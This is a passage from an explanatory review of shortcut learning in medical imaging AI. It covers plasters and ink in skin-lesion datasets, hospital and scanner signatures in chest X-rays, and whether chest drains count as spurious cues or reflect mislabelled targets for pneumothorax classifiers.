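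Another limitation is that the experiment hides the lesion. It shows that the margins of the image contain enough information to predict the label, but an ordinary network might not use them when the lesion is visible. Paired tests like the Heidelberg ones are therefore still necessary.

Bissoto and colleagues then added medical information by giving the network maps of five structures that dermatologists look for, such as pigment networks and streaks. Adding a map to the full image didn't improve the results, and networks that saw only the mapped structures did worse than networks that saw only the skin around the lesion. The maps were fairly coarse, which may be part of the reason. Bissoto, Valle and Avila later tested ways of removing such biases in *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?* (2020).

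### Plasters beside benign moles

The strongest known cue in the ISIC archive is a large coloured plaster next to the mole. In *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021) give the counts for the 21,804 images they downloaded.

| Group | Images |
|---|---|
| Benign, plaster | 8,973 |
| Benign, no plaster | 10,325 |
| Malignant, plaster | 0 |
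| Malignant, no plaster | 2,506 |

Plasters appear in 46% of the benign images and none of the malignant ones. A program that looked only for plasters, and treated every image without one as equally suspicious, would rank the malignant image higher in those 46% of comparisons and tie in the rest:

AUC ≈ 0.46 × 1 + 0.54 × 0.5 = 0.73

Researchers disagree about what the coloured patches in these images are. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, call them band-aids, while Nauta and colleagues describe them as colour calibration charts. *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (2025) traces them to a study of moles in children, whose investigators placed large coloured patches next to healthy lesions. A patient whose image contains a patch is therefore probably a child, and melanoma is rare in children.

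This makes it hard to tell how much a classifier gains from the plaster itself. Rieger and colleagues trained a VGG16, a standard image network, on the full collection. Its AUC was 0.93 on all test images and 0.87 on those without plasters. A second network, trained after they removed every image with a plaster, had almost the same AUCs, 0.93 and 0.88, so the difference between the two test sets is not a reliable measure of the benefit of recognising plasters.

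If about 46% of the benign test images had plasters, the second network's AUC on those images was roughly 0.99, although its training images contained no plasters. The moles beside plasters are probably just easy to tell from melanomas. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023) suggests this may be because these images consistently show the lesion at a smaller scale.

A plaster could still do harm if a network classified a melanoma as benign because of the plaster beside it. ISIC has no images of melanomas beside plasters, so nobody can calculate accuracy for that group, and a worst-group score over the other three groups leaves out the most important failure.

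Nauta and colleagues filled the gap by making the missing images. They trained a VGG16 in the usual way, cut plasters out of benign images and pasted them into malignant test images. After discarding images in which the plaster covered part of the lesion, they had 361. For the opposite test, they used a second network to replace the plasters in benign images with artificial skin. They measured reliance as the average change in the predicted probability p of the correct class:

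Mean absolute deviation = (1/n) Σ_i |p(altered image i) − p(original image i)|

The researchers also counted how often adding or removing a plaster changed the network's diagnosis. Adding one significantly increased the number of malignant lesions that the network classified as benign. Removing plasters from benign images showed that the network had partly relied on them in those images too. To check whether the artificial skin used to replace the plasters affected the diagnosis, the researchers also painted it into random spots in images without plasters.

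Such tests are more reliable than heat maps, which colour the parts of an image that seem to have influenced a prediction. In *Patchnet* (2017), an early paper on ISIC images, a heat map marked the plasters beside two benign lesions as signs of malignancy, although plasters in ISIC are associated with benign lesions. In *CAMEO* (2026), heat maps consistently highlighted a ruler in the corner of images from HAM10000, a widely used collection of pigmented lesions. The paper attributes this to the heat-map method, which responds strongly to sharp edges. A highlighted ruler may therefore reflect the method more than the classifier. Rieger and colleagues instead used explanations during training, penalising the network when it gave weight to the plaster.

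### Tests on newer models

Recent studies still find that classifiers react to these objects. In *A Study of Artifacts on Melanoma Classification under Diffusion-Based Perturbations*, Jin and Ghassemi (2025) used an image generator to add one kind of object at a time to skin images. This gave them image pairs like those from Heidelberg without photographing patients again. Across three public collections, classifiers were most sensitive to ink, rulers and patches. They also found that networks trained on whole images performed better than networks trained on the lesion alone, so cropping images to the lesion can make classification worse.

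Janizek, Lateef and colleagues (2026), in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, looked at models that take both text and images. They asked OpenFlamingo-3B-Instruct, a small open model, whether a lesion was benign or malignant, and searched thousands of words for visual concepts that affected the answer. For each word, a separate model rated how well it described each image. The researchers then found the direction v in the tested model's internal activations a that best tracked these ratings, and measured how the score S for "malignant" changed along it:

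Importance of a concept = (1/N) Σ_i ∇S(a_i) · v

The words that raised the score included "tattoo" and "purpura/petechiae" (small bleeds under the skin). The images that best matched these words showed blue and purple ink marks.

To test whether ink had this effect, the researchers added purple and blue dots to computer-generated images of skin. When the prompt contained only the question, the dots made the answer "malignant" more likely on both light and dark skin. Adding example images with their diagnoses to the prompt removed this effect on light skin but not on dark skin. A single test of a multimodal model may therefore miss its reliance on ink, which can change with the prompt and the patient's skin tone.

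Adding examples also made the model less accurate on light skin and more accurate on dark skin, a pattern that an earlier study had found in ChatGPT-4o. The model could have lost some of its accuracy on light skin because it stopped using ink that had helped it before, but the experiment did not test this. OpenFlamingo dates from 2023 and is far weaker than the best models of late 2026, so the result doesn't show how strongly ink affects those models. The method needs access to a model's internal workings, which companies don't usually give for their commercial systems.

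Skin classifiers also use real signs of disease. Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, generated series of skin images that gradually increased a pigmentation feature dermatologists use to diagnose melanoma. This raised the melanoma score in all 15 classifiers trained on ISIC 2020 and all six trained on HAM10000. For the ISIC classifiers, the log-odds rose by 3.12 on average, which multiplies the predicted odds of melanoma by about 23. After adjusting for differences in score scale, the response was about four times that of classifiers trained on shuffled labels.

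The intervention was less precise than adding ink to a photograph, because increasing the pigmentation also changed other features of the lesion, including its blue-white veil, another sign of melanoma. The rise therefore can't be attributed to pigmentation alone. Rahman and colleagues also describe an earlier audit of five dermatology classifiers by DeGrave and colleagues. The classifiers used pigmentation in the lesion, as dermatologists do, but also responded to the texture of the surrounding skin and the photograph's colour balance.

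## Hospital marks and hospital image style in chest X-rays

A drain, ruler or plaster covers part of an image and is visible to anyone who looks for it. A hospital's scanners, software and way of positioning patients leave traces across the whole image, many of them hard to see. Researchers discovered these traces when they tested pneumonia classifiers at hospitals that had not supplied the training images.

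In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues gathered 158,323 frontal chest X-rays from three American hospital systems, including the NIH, whose images are the ChestX-ray14 collection.

| Hospital system | Images | Patients | Mean age | Labelled pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH Clinical Center | 112,120 | 30,805 | 46.9 | 1.2% |
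| Mount Sinai, New York | 42,396 | 12,904 | 63.2 | 34.2% |
| Indiana University network | 3,807 | 3,683 | 49.6 | 1.0% |

Mount Sinai's rate is so high partly because most of its images came from portable scanners, which staff use for inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. All the Indiana patients were outpatients. The labels also differ because the program that labelled the Mount Sinai reports counted pneumonia as present even when the radiologist had only mentioned it as a possibility.

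The researchers trained a DenseNet-121, modelled on CheXNet, on images from NIH, Mount Sinai or both. They tested each version on new patients from those two systems and on all the Indiana images. The table gives the AUC for pneumonia.

| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | Indiana | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 | 0.773 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 | 0.862 |
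| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 | 0.931 |

The NIH and Mount Sinai models each did significantly worse on the other hospital's X-rays than on their own hospital's. Neither did significantly worse on Indiana's X-rays, but only 39 of those showed pneumonia, so the test could easily have missed a real drop.

The model trained on both hospital systems had an AUC of 0.931 on the pooled test set and 0.815 in Indiana. That was still the highest Indiana score of the three models, so pooling the data doesn't seem to have made the model worse. The 0.931 was misleadingly high. When the two systems were tested separately, the model's AUCs were only 0.733 and 0.805, about as good as those of models trained on each system alone.

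### A good score from the hospital alone

The explanation lies in how the AUC compares patients. Imagine a program that ignores the lungs, and gives every Mount Sinai image the same high score and every NIH image the same low one. The pooled test set had 8,388 images from Mount Sinai and 22,062 from NIH. At the reported rates, about 2,870 of the Mount Sinai images and 265 of the NIH images would show pneumonia. If we pair each image that shows pneumonia with each one that doesn't, we get:

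| Image with pneumonia | Image without | Share of pairs | Program's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | NIH | 73.0% | Right |
| Same system as the other image | Same system | 25.3% | Tied |
| NIH | Mount Sinai | 1.7% | Wrong |

AUC ≈ 0.730 + ½ × 0.253 ≈ 0.86

Zech and colleagues tested a model of this kind, which ranked images only by their hospital's pneumonia rate, and it scored 0.861.

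Given the same shares, the trained network must have ranked at least about 98% of the pairs in the first row correctly to reach 0.931 overall, because its AUC was only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within NIH. Some of this accuracy may be legitimate, because a very sick inpatient with pneumonia is easier to tell from a healthy outpatient than from another inpatient. But the network could also have ranked these pairs correctly by recognising the hospital.

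### Changing the pneumonia rates on purpose

To test this, the researchers built five training sets, each with 10,000 patients from NIH and 10,000 from Mount Sinai. Every set had an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, with equal rates for men and women, and only the split of pneumonia cases between the hospitals changed. The third column below is calculated in the same way as the 0.86 above, assuming the test images had the same rates as the training images.

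| Pneumonia at NIH | Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | AUC from hospital alone | Network, pooled test | Network, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When the two hospitals had equal pneumonia rates, the network did as well in Indiana as on the pooled test. As the rates moved apart, its pooled score rose and its Indiana score fell, whichever hospital had more pneumonia. The rise in the pooled score in both cases is good evidence that the network used the hospital an image came from to predict pneumonia.

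The evidence for harm in Indiana is weaker. The 95% intervals for the lowest Indiana score (0.552 to 0.730) and the balanced one (0.645 to 0.819) overlap. In the extreme sets, nearly all the pneumonia images also came from a single hospital, and this narrower range of examples could have lowered the Indiana score by itself. Later test sets control the link between hospital and diagnosis more closely.

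### More than a metal marker

Zech and colleagues also trained a separate network to identify which hospital system an X-ray came from. It was correct for 99.95% of the images from NIH, 99.98% from Mount Sinai and 95.6% from Indiana.

Researchers used heat maps to find which parts of the image identified the hospital. The last layers of the network divide the image into a 7 × 7 grid, and the researchers calculated which hospital each square would indicate by itself. The corners had a strong influence. In some images, the map highlighted the metal marker that technicians place in the corner to show left and right, which looks different at each hospital.

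The marker is easy to cover, but other parts of the image also identify the hospital. In 100 NIH images, an average of 36 of the 49 squares each identified the hospital with at least 95% certainty, and no image had fewer than 21 such squares. The squares are not independent clues, because each also carries information from the pixels around it. Even so, the pattern suggests that the hospital shows in the general style of the image, which depends on things like scanner settings, processing and file compression.

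Dack and Dai (2025), in *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, tested this by removing the obvious marks. They took 100,000 images each from ChestX-ray14, CheXpert, MIMIC-CXR and PadChest and converted them all to the same size and file format. Then they trained networks to identify which collection each image came from, a task where guessing would be right 25% of the time. The table gives the results for a ResNet-50.

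| What the network received | Average F1 score |
|---|---|
| Image cropped to the lungs, top corners blacked out | 99.3% |
| Heart and lung tissue only | 99.0% |
| Outlines of the organs | 88.6% |
| Filled-in shapes of the organs | 86.6% |

(The F1 score combines the share of a collection's images that the network found with the share of its answers that were correct.)

So a network can identify the source without the marker, the lettering or the borders. The outlines contain no image texture, so the network must identify their source from the patients' build, age or position, or from how each hospital frames the chest. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likewise found strong, easily learned signatures in these four collections. Some of these signatures may come from how each institution prepared its files for release, which would make the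 collections easier to tell apart than the hospitals' everyday images.

X-rays can also differ between departments within a single hospital system. At Mount Sinai, a network correctly identified whether portable X-rays came from the wards or the emergency department in all 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). The researchers later inspected the images and found that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers. The hospital's archive also stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. A model trained and used at one hospital can therefore still have this problem.

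### Hip fractures and the scanner

In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) measured how much such circumstances contribute to a diagnosis. They collected 23,602 hip X-rays from 9,024 patients, and 3% of the X-rays showed a fracture. They also had records of five patient traits, such as age and whether the patient had recently fallen, and 14 hospital variables, such as the scanner, the department and whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority.

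Features that an Inception-v3 network extracted from the X-ray predicted all 19 of these variables better than chance. The AUC was 1.00 for the scanner model, 0.79 for whether the order was marked as priority, and 0.78 for the fracture itself. The hospital variables predicted fractures better than the image did, with an AUC of 0.89.

The researchers then made new test sets in which half the images showed a fracture. With each set, they chose the other half to match the fracture cases in more ways, so that the patient's circumstances were less useful for predicting a fracture.

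| Matched on | AUC for fracture |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.77 |
| Age and sex | 0.76 |
| All patient traits | 0.67 |
| Patient traits and hospital variables | 0.52 |

With full matching, the model was no better than guessing (95% interval 0.46 to 0.58). It had apparently learned very little about what a fracture looks like, possibly because it had only 572 fracture images to learn from.

Gale and colleagues built a stronger detector, which had an AUC of 0.99 on both the random and the matched images in the same kind of test, although there were fewer variables to match on. A classifier may not depend on the scanner even when the scanner predicts the diagnosis.

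A model's reliance on circumstances can be a problem even if they predict the disease everywhere. As with ink beside a mole, the image score then partly repeats what the doctor already knows, such as that the patient has had a fall. Badgeley and colleagues simulated a doctor who overlooks this overlap by combining the image score with the patient traits as if they were independent, which gave an AUC of 0.84. A model trained on both, which could allow for the overlap, reached 0.86. The loss is small, but the doctor would also be overconfident when the two sources agree.

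*Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context* (2025) found that discharge summaries from earlier hospital stays often contain enough information to predict the labels of a later chest X-ray without the image.

### COVID-19 images from separate collections

Each hospital in the pneumonia study had patients with and without the disease. By contrast, many early COVID-19 classifiers were trained on positive images from one collection and negative images from another, so any feature that identified the collection could also be used to predict the diagnosis.

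DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, reproduced this design. Their first dataset combined ChestX-ray14, which predates the pandemic, with 408 images that other researchers had gathered from journal figures and websites. The second took both positive and negative images from the Valencia region of Spain, with PadChest as the main source of negatives. They trained a DenseNet-121 on each dataset and tested it on both.

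| Trained on | AUC, same dataset | AUC, other dataset |
|---|---|---|
| ChestX-ray14 and journal or web images | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Valencia region | 0.995 | 0.70 |

On the other dataset, the first model lost about half of its advantage over guessing. The second lost about 60%, although its training images all came from one region. The gap remained when DeGrave and colleagues counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. This is evidence against the explanation that the models did worse because the disease looked different. That explanation was plausible because journals tend to print clear cases, while the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests and included patients whose lungs looked normal.

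They then edited images to test particular cues, as the Heidelberg group did with scale bars. They swapped the left–right markers between the X-rays of a patient with COVID-19 and a patient without it. The first patient's log-odds of COVID-19 fell from 10.00 to 4.37. The second patient's rose from −13.86 to −0.01, raising the predicted probability from about one in a million to about one in two. Hardly any of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size had as large an effect. Moving another patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where they usually appeared in the COVID-19 images, raised the log-odds by about 6.5.

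These single examples show that a marker can have a huge effect, but not how often it does. To look for cues more broadly, the team trained an image generator to turn negative X-rays into convincing positive ones and vice versa. The generator changed the density of the lungs, as real disease would, but also the markers and the brightness of the borders.

Testing at another hospital doesn't catch every cue of this kind. Patient position differed between positive and negative images in a similar way in both datasets, so a network that used it would have kept some of its advantage on the other dataset. Part of the scores of 0.76 and 0.70 may therefore also come from shortcuts.

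### Encoding the hospital and relying on it

A network that can name the hospital shows that the information is in the image. It doesn't follow that a disease classifier uses it. Suppose that an encoder turns an image into a list of features h, and a linear classifier with weights w calculates the disease score w · h. If the same patient had gone to a different hospital, the features would have changed by some amount d, and the score would have changed by

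w · d

The encoder encodes the hospital if d is large and consistent enough for another classifier, called a probe, to detect. The disease classifier relies on the hospital only if w · d is not zero. A non-zero w · d can reduce the training loss when disease rates differ between hospitals, as in the pneumonia experiment.

Recent encoders still encode an X-ray's source. Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision*, probed 18 public encoders with X-rays from 79 American sites. On average, the probes correctly predicted which of 15 manufacturers made the scanner for 86% of images, and which of 37 institutions the image came from for 47%. Always predicting the most common manufacturer would have been correct for 32% of images, and the most common institution for 20%.

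This may be a property of the images more than of the encoders. *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (Rahbar, 2026) probed brain scans from six sites, using a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A pretrained encoder scored 0.948, and an untrained copy with random weights scored 0.956. The scans scored 0.95 without any encoder, even when shrunk to 12 × 12 × 12 points. If the same is true of X-rays, almost any encoder will encode the hospital, and a successful probe is not evidence that the encoder learned a shortcut.

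Removing information about the hospital is difficult, and the benefit is uncertain. In *Feature-level Site Leakage Reduction for Cross-Hospital Chest X-ray Transfer*, Bouaziz and Chebouba (2026) trained a ResNet-18 encoder on images from NIH and Stanford, penalizing it when a second network could tell the two sources apart. The penalty lowered the accuracy of a probe that predicted the source from 98.9% to 85.0%, where guessing gives 50%. With the penalty, the AUC of a pneumonia classifier trained on NIH labels fell from 0.780 to 0.724 on one test collection and rose from 0.731 to 0.800 on the Stanford images. Neither change is strong evidence, because the first varied widely over three training runs and the Stanford test had only eight images with pneumonia.

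Pedersen and colleagues come closer to testing whether a classifier relies on the scanner. They trained linear classifiers on PadChest images, using MedCLIP's frozen encoder, and compared results for the hospital's two makes of scanner, Philips and Imaging Dynamics. They found no clear sign that the classifier for an enlarged heart used the make of scanner as a cue. That cue would have helped little, because the condition appeared in roughly 9% of the training images from each make.

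Pneumothorax was about eight times as common on the Philips machines, although still rare at 0.6%. The classifier's AUC was 0.801 on Philips images and 0.852 on Imaging Dynamics images, but the pooled AUC was higher than both, at 0.875, as in the pneumonia study. The paper treats its evidence on this scanner cue as inconclusive, partly because the test set had only four Imaging Dynamics images with a pneumothorax.

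If each scanner's AUC compares only images from that scanner, the published counts imply that the classifier ranked Philips images with a pneumothorax above Philips images without one 80% of the time, but above Imaging Dynamics images without one between 94% and 99% of the time. The positive images are the same in both comparisons, so images without a pneumothorax must have scored higher when they came from the Philips machines. The classifier may have relied on the scanner, or the hospital may have used the Philips machines for sicker patients, whose other problems raised the score. X-rays of the same patients on both machines would separate the two explanations.

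## Is a chest drain a spurious cue, or is the label wrong?

A chest drain is often present because of the disease, whereas a scanner leaves the same traces on an X-ray whether or not the patient is ill. A classifier is therefore less obviously wrong to use the drain than to use the scanner's traces. The fault could also lie in the labels, or in the choice of what the classifier should detect.

### Three causal stories

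Drains, ink and hospital style each come to accompany a disease in a different way. With an arrow from each cause to its effect, the three stories are:

- Chest drain: pneumothorax → diagnosis → treatment → drain in the image
- Ink or ruler: suspicious-looking lesion → clinician's concern → ink or ruler in the image
- Hospital style: image style ← hospital → share of patients with the disease

The disease causes the drain because doctors find the disease and treat it with one. This link exists at any hospital that uses drains, but only once treatment has started. A working drain also removes the air, so the cue can appear in the image just as the visible disease disappears.

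A clinician who marks a skin lesion in ink is responding to the same lesion that the classifier later sees, so the ink reflects the clinician's opinion rather than a diagnosis. How well the ink predicts melanoma depends on the clinician's judgement and on local habits.

Hospital style and disease don't cause each other, so the link between them can change as soon as a classifier moves to another hospital.

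Of the three cues, only the hospital mark clearly fits the usual statistical meaning of "spurious". Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, describe a spurious correlation as a non-causal one, arising by chance or because a third variable affects both things. They cite a popular view that a correlation is causal if changing one variable also changes the other. Preventing a pneumothorax would usually prevent the drain, so the correlation between the two is causal on this view. Skin markings are harder to classify because they depend directly on how a lesion looks and only indirectly on what the lesion is.

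Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, give a precise meaning to the demand that a model ignore a cue. Let X(z) be the image that would have resulted if the cue had taken the value z and nothing else had been interfered with. A classifier f is counterfactually invariant to the cue if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all cue values z and z′

The Heidelberg photographs of the same moles with and without ink come close to testing this condition directly. But for a chest drain, "without the drain" can mean two things. An editor could remove the tube from the picture and leave the lung unchanged, or the doctors could have decided not to insert a drain, in which case the lung might also be more collapsed.

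A classifier that gave the same score in the second comparison would have to ignore the air, because treatment changes the air too. Veitch and colleagues prove more generally that a counterfactually invariant classifier leaves out any part of the input that both the label and the cue affect, even where that part would be useful in every setting. So asking a classifier to ignore the drain only makes sense if "the drain" means the tube's appearance, not the treatment.

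### The argument for ignoring the drain

Most of the case against the drain comes from the 2019 audit by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A drain is a trace of treatment and not a sign of the disease itself.
2. Patients have no drain at the time when a diagnosis matters most.
3. A classifier that uses drains does worse on those patients.
4. The classifier should therefore ignore drains.

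The first premise is true, but something can be good evidence of a disease without being part of it. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call the drain a "non-causal image feature", presumably because a drain doesn't make a lung collapse. The faint line at the edge of the lung that radiologists look for doesn't make it collapse either, and is also a consequence of the disease.

Some definitions obscure whether a drain is evidence of pneumothorax. The survey by Ye and colleagues defines a spurious attribute as "non-predictive" of the label. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) describes an audit of the features available to a pneumothorax classifier. The audit's instructions defined a spurious cue as something that is not itself evidence of pneumothorax, and listed drains as examples alongside image borders and printed text. An audit like this can show whether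 a model has learned to represent drains, but it assumes that drains are not evidence.

By the ordinary standard, they are. In the SIIM-ACR subset, drains appear in 74% of the images with a pneumothorax and 11% of those without. The ratio of these shares tells us how much a drain should change the odds of pneumothorax:

Drain present: 0.737 / 0.112 ≈ 6.6

Drain absent: 0.263 / 0.888 ≈ 0.30

The second premise is right about initial diagnosis. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues point out that an untreated pneumothorax can kill, while a treated one is usually benign. But doctors also X-ray patients with drains to see whether the lung has re-expanded, and for that purpose the images with drains are the important ones.

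There is good evidence for the third premise in the networks that researchers have tested, but it isn't true of every possible classifier. Suppose that an ideal classifier combines the evidence from the lungs with the evidence from the drain, and that the two are independent once we know whether the patient has a pneumothorax:

Odds of pneumothorax = prior odds × lung evidence × drain evidence

Since 6.6 / 0.30 ≈ 22, a patient without a drain would need lung evidence 22 times as strong to get the same score as a patient with one. If the hospital used a single threshold for everyone, the classifier would miss many undrained cases. But the drain term is the same for all undrained patients, so it doesn't change their ranking relative to each other, and a lower threshold for these patients would offset it.

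Real networks may also learn too little about lungs when the drain makes training easy. CheXNet ranked patients poorly even on emergency X-rays without tubes, and changing the threshold could not have fixed that.

The conclusion is therefore reasonable advice for training such networks to find new cases, but too strong as a general rule. It also assumes that "pneumothorax" is the right label to predict and that the images are labelled correctly.

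### Are the labels of treated patients wrong?

Oakden-Rayner first suspected that the labels were wrong, rather than that drains were a spurious cue, because many of the drained lungs in ChestX-ray14 no longer looked collapsed. On this view, a model that relies on drains has correctly learned bad labels. A patient with a drain may "technically" have a pneumothorax, as the 2019 review puts it, but if the image shows no air around the lung, a model can learn little from it except what a drain looks like.

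The way radiologists write reports makes such errors likely. About 84% of the images in ChestX-ray14 come from patients with more than one X-ray, and 45% from patients with more than ten. Many are probably intensive-care patients whose X-rays change little from day to day. A report may mention a pneumothorax that has almost gone, and the labelling software may count it as present. The software may also miss a pneumothorax that is still there, because radiologists often leave out what everyone already knows or write only that nothing has changed. Some of the images labelled "no pneumothorax" may therefore show a pneumothorax as well as a drain.

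The review's figures understate the problem if the aim is to find visible air. Oakden-Rayner judged that 90% of 50 pneumothorax labels were correct, but only 60% of those without a drain. If 40 of the 50 images had drains, 39 of those 40 must have been judged correct. That is hard to reconcile with the review's remark that many of them showed no other sign of pneumothorax, unless the drain counted as a sign. If half of the 40 had no visible air, only 26 of the 50 labels, or 52%, would correspond to visible air.

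SIIM-ACR allows a check on the software's labels, because radiologists marked the air in each positive image. Li and colleagues drew their balanced set from 10,675 images, which would leave 8,296 negatives if they kept every positive. If the 2,379 negatives they used were a random sample of these, about 930 of the 8,296 had a drain. Even if the labelling software had called all 930 a pneumothorax, the radiologists would have rejected only 35% of the drained images it labelled positive. The real share is probably lower, since doctors also use drains to remove fluid. But the radiologists could see the drains, which may have made them more willing to mark air when they were unsure.

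Better labels don't remove the link between drains and pneumothorax. Drains still appear in 74% of the positive images in SIIM-ACR. In *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays*, Graf, Sitek and colleagues (2020) used a public test set whose labels radiologists had settled by adjudication, and 156 of its 195 positive images had drains. CheXNet's AUC on that set was 0.914 with drains and 0.816 without. The lower figure is based on only 39 positive images, but wrong labels are unlikely to explain the gap.

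### Is "pneumothorax" the wrong target?

An accurate label can still record the wrong thing. A hospital that wants warnings about patients in danger needs to know who has an untreated or unnoticed pneumothorax, and has little use for a warning about a patient whose drain is already in place.

Graf and colleagues built a system to find pneumothoraces missing from radiologists' reports. Separate components detected pneumothorax, detected drains and checked the report. The system raised an alarm only if it found a pneumothorax, no drain and no mention of pneumothorax in the report. They excluded patients with drains because a drain shows that somebody already knows about the problem. The system flagged 62 of 20,000 X-ray studies, and a radiologist confirmed nine missed cases among them. Nobody read all 20,000 studies again, so the number of cases that the system itself missed is unknown.

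The SIIM-ACR counts show how much depends on the target label. Suppose the label is "untreated pneumothorax" and we count every patient without a drain as untreated.

| Group | Images | Label "pneumothorax" | Label "untreated pneumothorax" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, drain | 1,753 | Positive | Negative |
| Pneumothorax, no drain | 626 | Positive | Positive |
| No pneumothorax, drain | 266 | Negative | Negative |
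| No pneumothorax, no drain | 2,113 | Negative | Negative |

There are now 626 positive images, and none has a drain. The drain used to suggest that a patient was positive, and now it rules this out. If a program scored every image without a drain as 1 and every image with one as 0, it would rank the 626 positives above the 2,019 negatives with drains and tie with the other 2,113:

AUC = (2,019 + ½ × 2,113) / 4,132 ≈ 0.74

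Now consider a classifier that finds the air perfectly and takes no notice of drains. With the old label its accuracy was 100% in all four groups, so it was perfectly robust. With the new label it raises 1,753 false alarms, and only 26% of its alarms are correct. Among patients with drains its accuracy is 13%. Its AUC is

(2,379 + ½ × 1,753) / 4,132 ≈ 0.79

This is only slightly better than classifying by drains alone. For this target, a classifier should not ignore drains.

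Defining the label as untreated pneumothorax also reduces the usual four groups to three, because no image with a drain can have that label. Collecting more images cannot fill the fourth group. The ISIC archive has no melanomas beside plasters either, but that is an accident of how researchers collected the images.

"No drain" is only a rough substitute for "untreated". Doctors may have seen a small pneumothorax and decided to wait. A drain can also fail, and a patient with a drain on one side could have a new pneumothorax on the other. A system that excludes everyone with a drain would miss both cases.

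Other targets are possible. *Automated detection of moderate and large pneumothorax on frontal chest X-rays* restricts the target by size. The American College of Radiology (ACR) has written a structured description of what an AI system for pneumothorax should report, with a separate field for new and former chest drains. According to SIIM (2019), the radiologists who prepared the SIIM-ACR annotations followed this description. Training a model only on whether an image contains marked air loses the distinction this field makes.

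### When the drain is real evidence

A radiologist who sees a drain knows that the patient probably had air or fluid around the lung, and looks more carefully for what is left. If that is sensible, it is hard to say why a classifier should not do the same. The drain would still be informative at another hospital that treats patients the same way.

A drain is weaker evidence of remaining air than it appears to be in the balanced SIIM-ACR set. Suppose 5% of a hospital's X-rays show a pneumothorax, and drains are as common as in SIIM-ACR within each group, patients with a pneumothorax and patients without one. A drain would then raise the probability of pneumothorax from 5% to about 26%, and its absence would lower it to about 1.5%.

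The evidence is also least useful in follow-up, where this view seems most attractive. If every patient on a ward has a drain, the drain can't show whose lung has re-expanded. It only helps when treated and untreated patients are on the same list, and there it moves attention towards the treated ones. Doctors also already know about the drain, as they do about ink beside a mole. If a classifier's score stayed high after the air had gone, it could even make them slower to remove the drain.

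### What researchers mean by "spurious"

People who disagree about drains may be using "spurious" in different senses. Bell and Wang reviewed 287 machine-learning papers on spurious correlations and found only 12 that used a causal definition. Most relied on one or more of four other reasons for objecting to a correlation. Their medical example is the metal marker in the pneumonia study. The same reasons can be applied to drains, but the results are less uniform.

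| Reason for calling a cue spurious | Papers | Hospital marker | Chest drain |
|---|---|---|---|
| It fails on new data | 126 | Yes, where disease rates differ | Yes before treatment, less so after it |
| It is irrelevant to the task | 104 | Yes | Depends on the target |
| Using it can do harm | 80 | Yes | Yes, if untreated cases go unnoticed |
| A person would not use it | 53 | Yes | No |
| The link is not causal | 12 | Yes | No |

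The marker is spurious in every sense, so it hardly matters which one a researcher has in mind, but for drains the choice matters a great deal. Bell and Wang also observe that researchers who want a model to work on new data rarely specify which data. A model that relies on drains might work well when moved from one intensive-care unit to another but fail in the emergency department of the same hospital.

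### Choosing a remedy

If the drain is a spurious cue, the obvious remedy is to train the model so that drains don't affect its score. How to do this depends on the causal relationship between the label and the image. Veitch and colleagues derive two conditions that researchers can check in ordinary data, without pairs of edited images. The first requires the scores to have the same distribution with and without the cue, and the second requires this only among images that share a label. The paper shows that the second is the right condition when the label causes the features of the input, as a disease does in an X-ray.

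The choice of condition matters in SIIM-ACR, where a perfect pneumothorax classifier would call 87% of the images with drains positive, but only 23% of those without. The first condition would penalise the classifier for this difference even though its predictions are correct, while the second would not. In one of Veitch and colleagues' experiments on product reviews, a penalty based on the wrong condition made the classifier more sensitive to the cue.

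With "untreated pneumothorax" as the label, the second condition has the opposite effect and requires the classifier to take account of the drain. A classifier that detected air and ignored drains would violate the condition, because it would give high scores to most negative images with drains and low scores to negative images without them. A robust training method can't correct a badly chosen target, and it may work against what the hospital wants.

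If the labels are wrong, the remedy is to have people read the images again. For *Detection of the location of pneumothorax in chest X-rays*, two emergency physicians reviewed the images labelled positive in random order and picked out 1,000 that did show a pneumothorax. Health Imaging's *Why deep learning trained on radiologist-labeled data may be worth added time* reports on a larger effort, in which four radiologists relabelled most of ChestX-ray14. Models trained on their labels did much better on those images than models trained on labels that software had extracted from reports.

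The radiologists labelled 5,138 images positive, and the software labelled 5,302 positive. Many labels could have changed despite this small difference, because newly found cases could have offset rejected ones. The totals also don't show how the radiologists labelled images of patients with a drain and no visible air.

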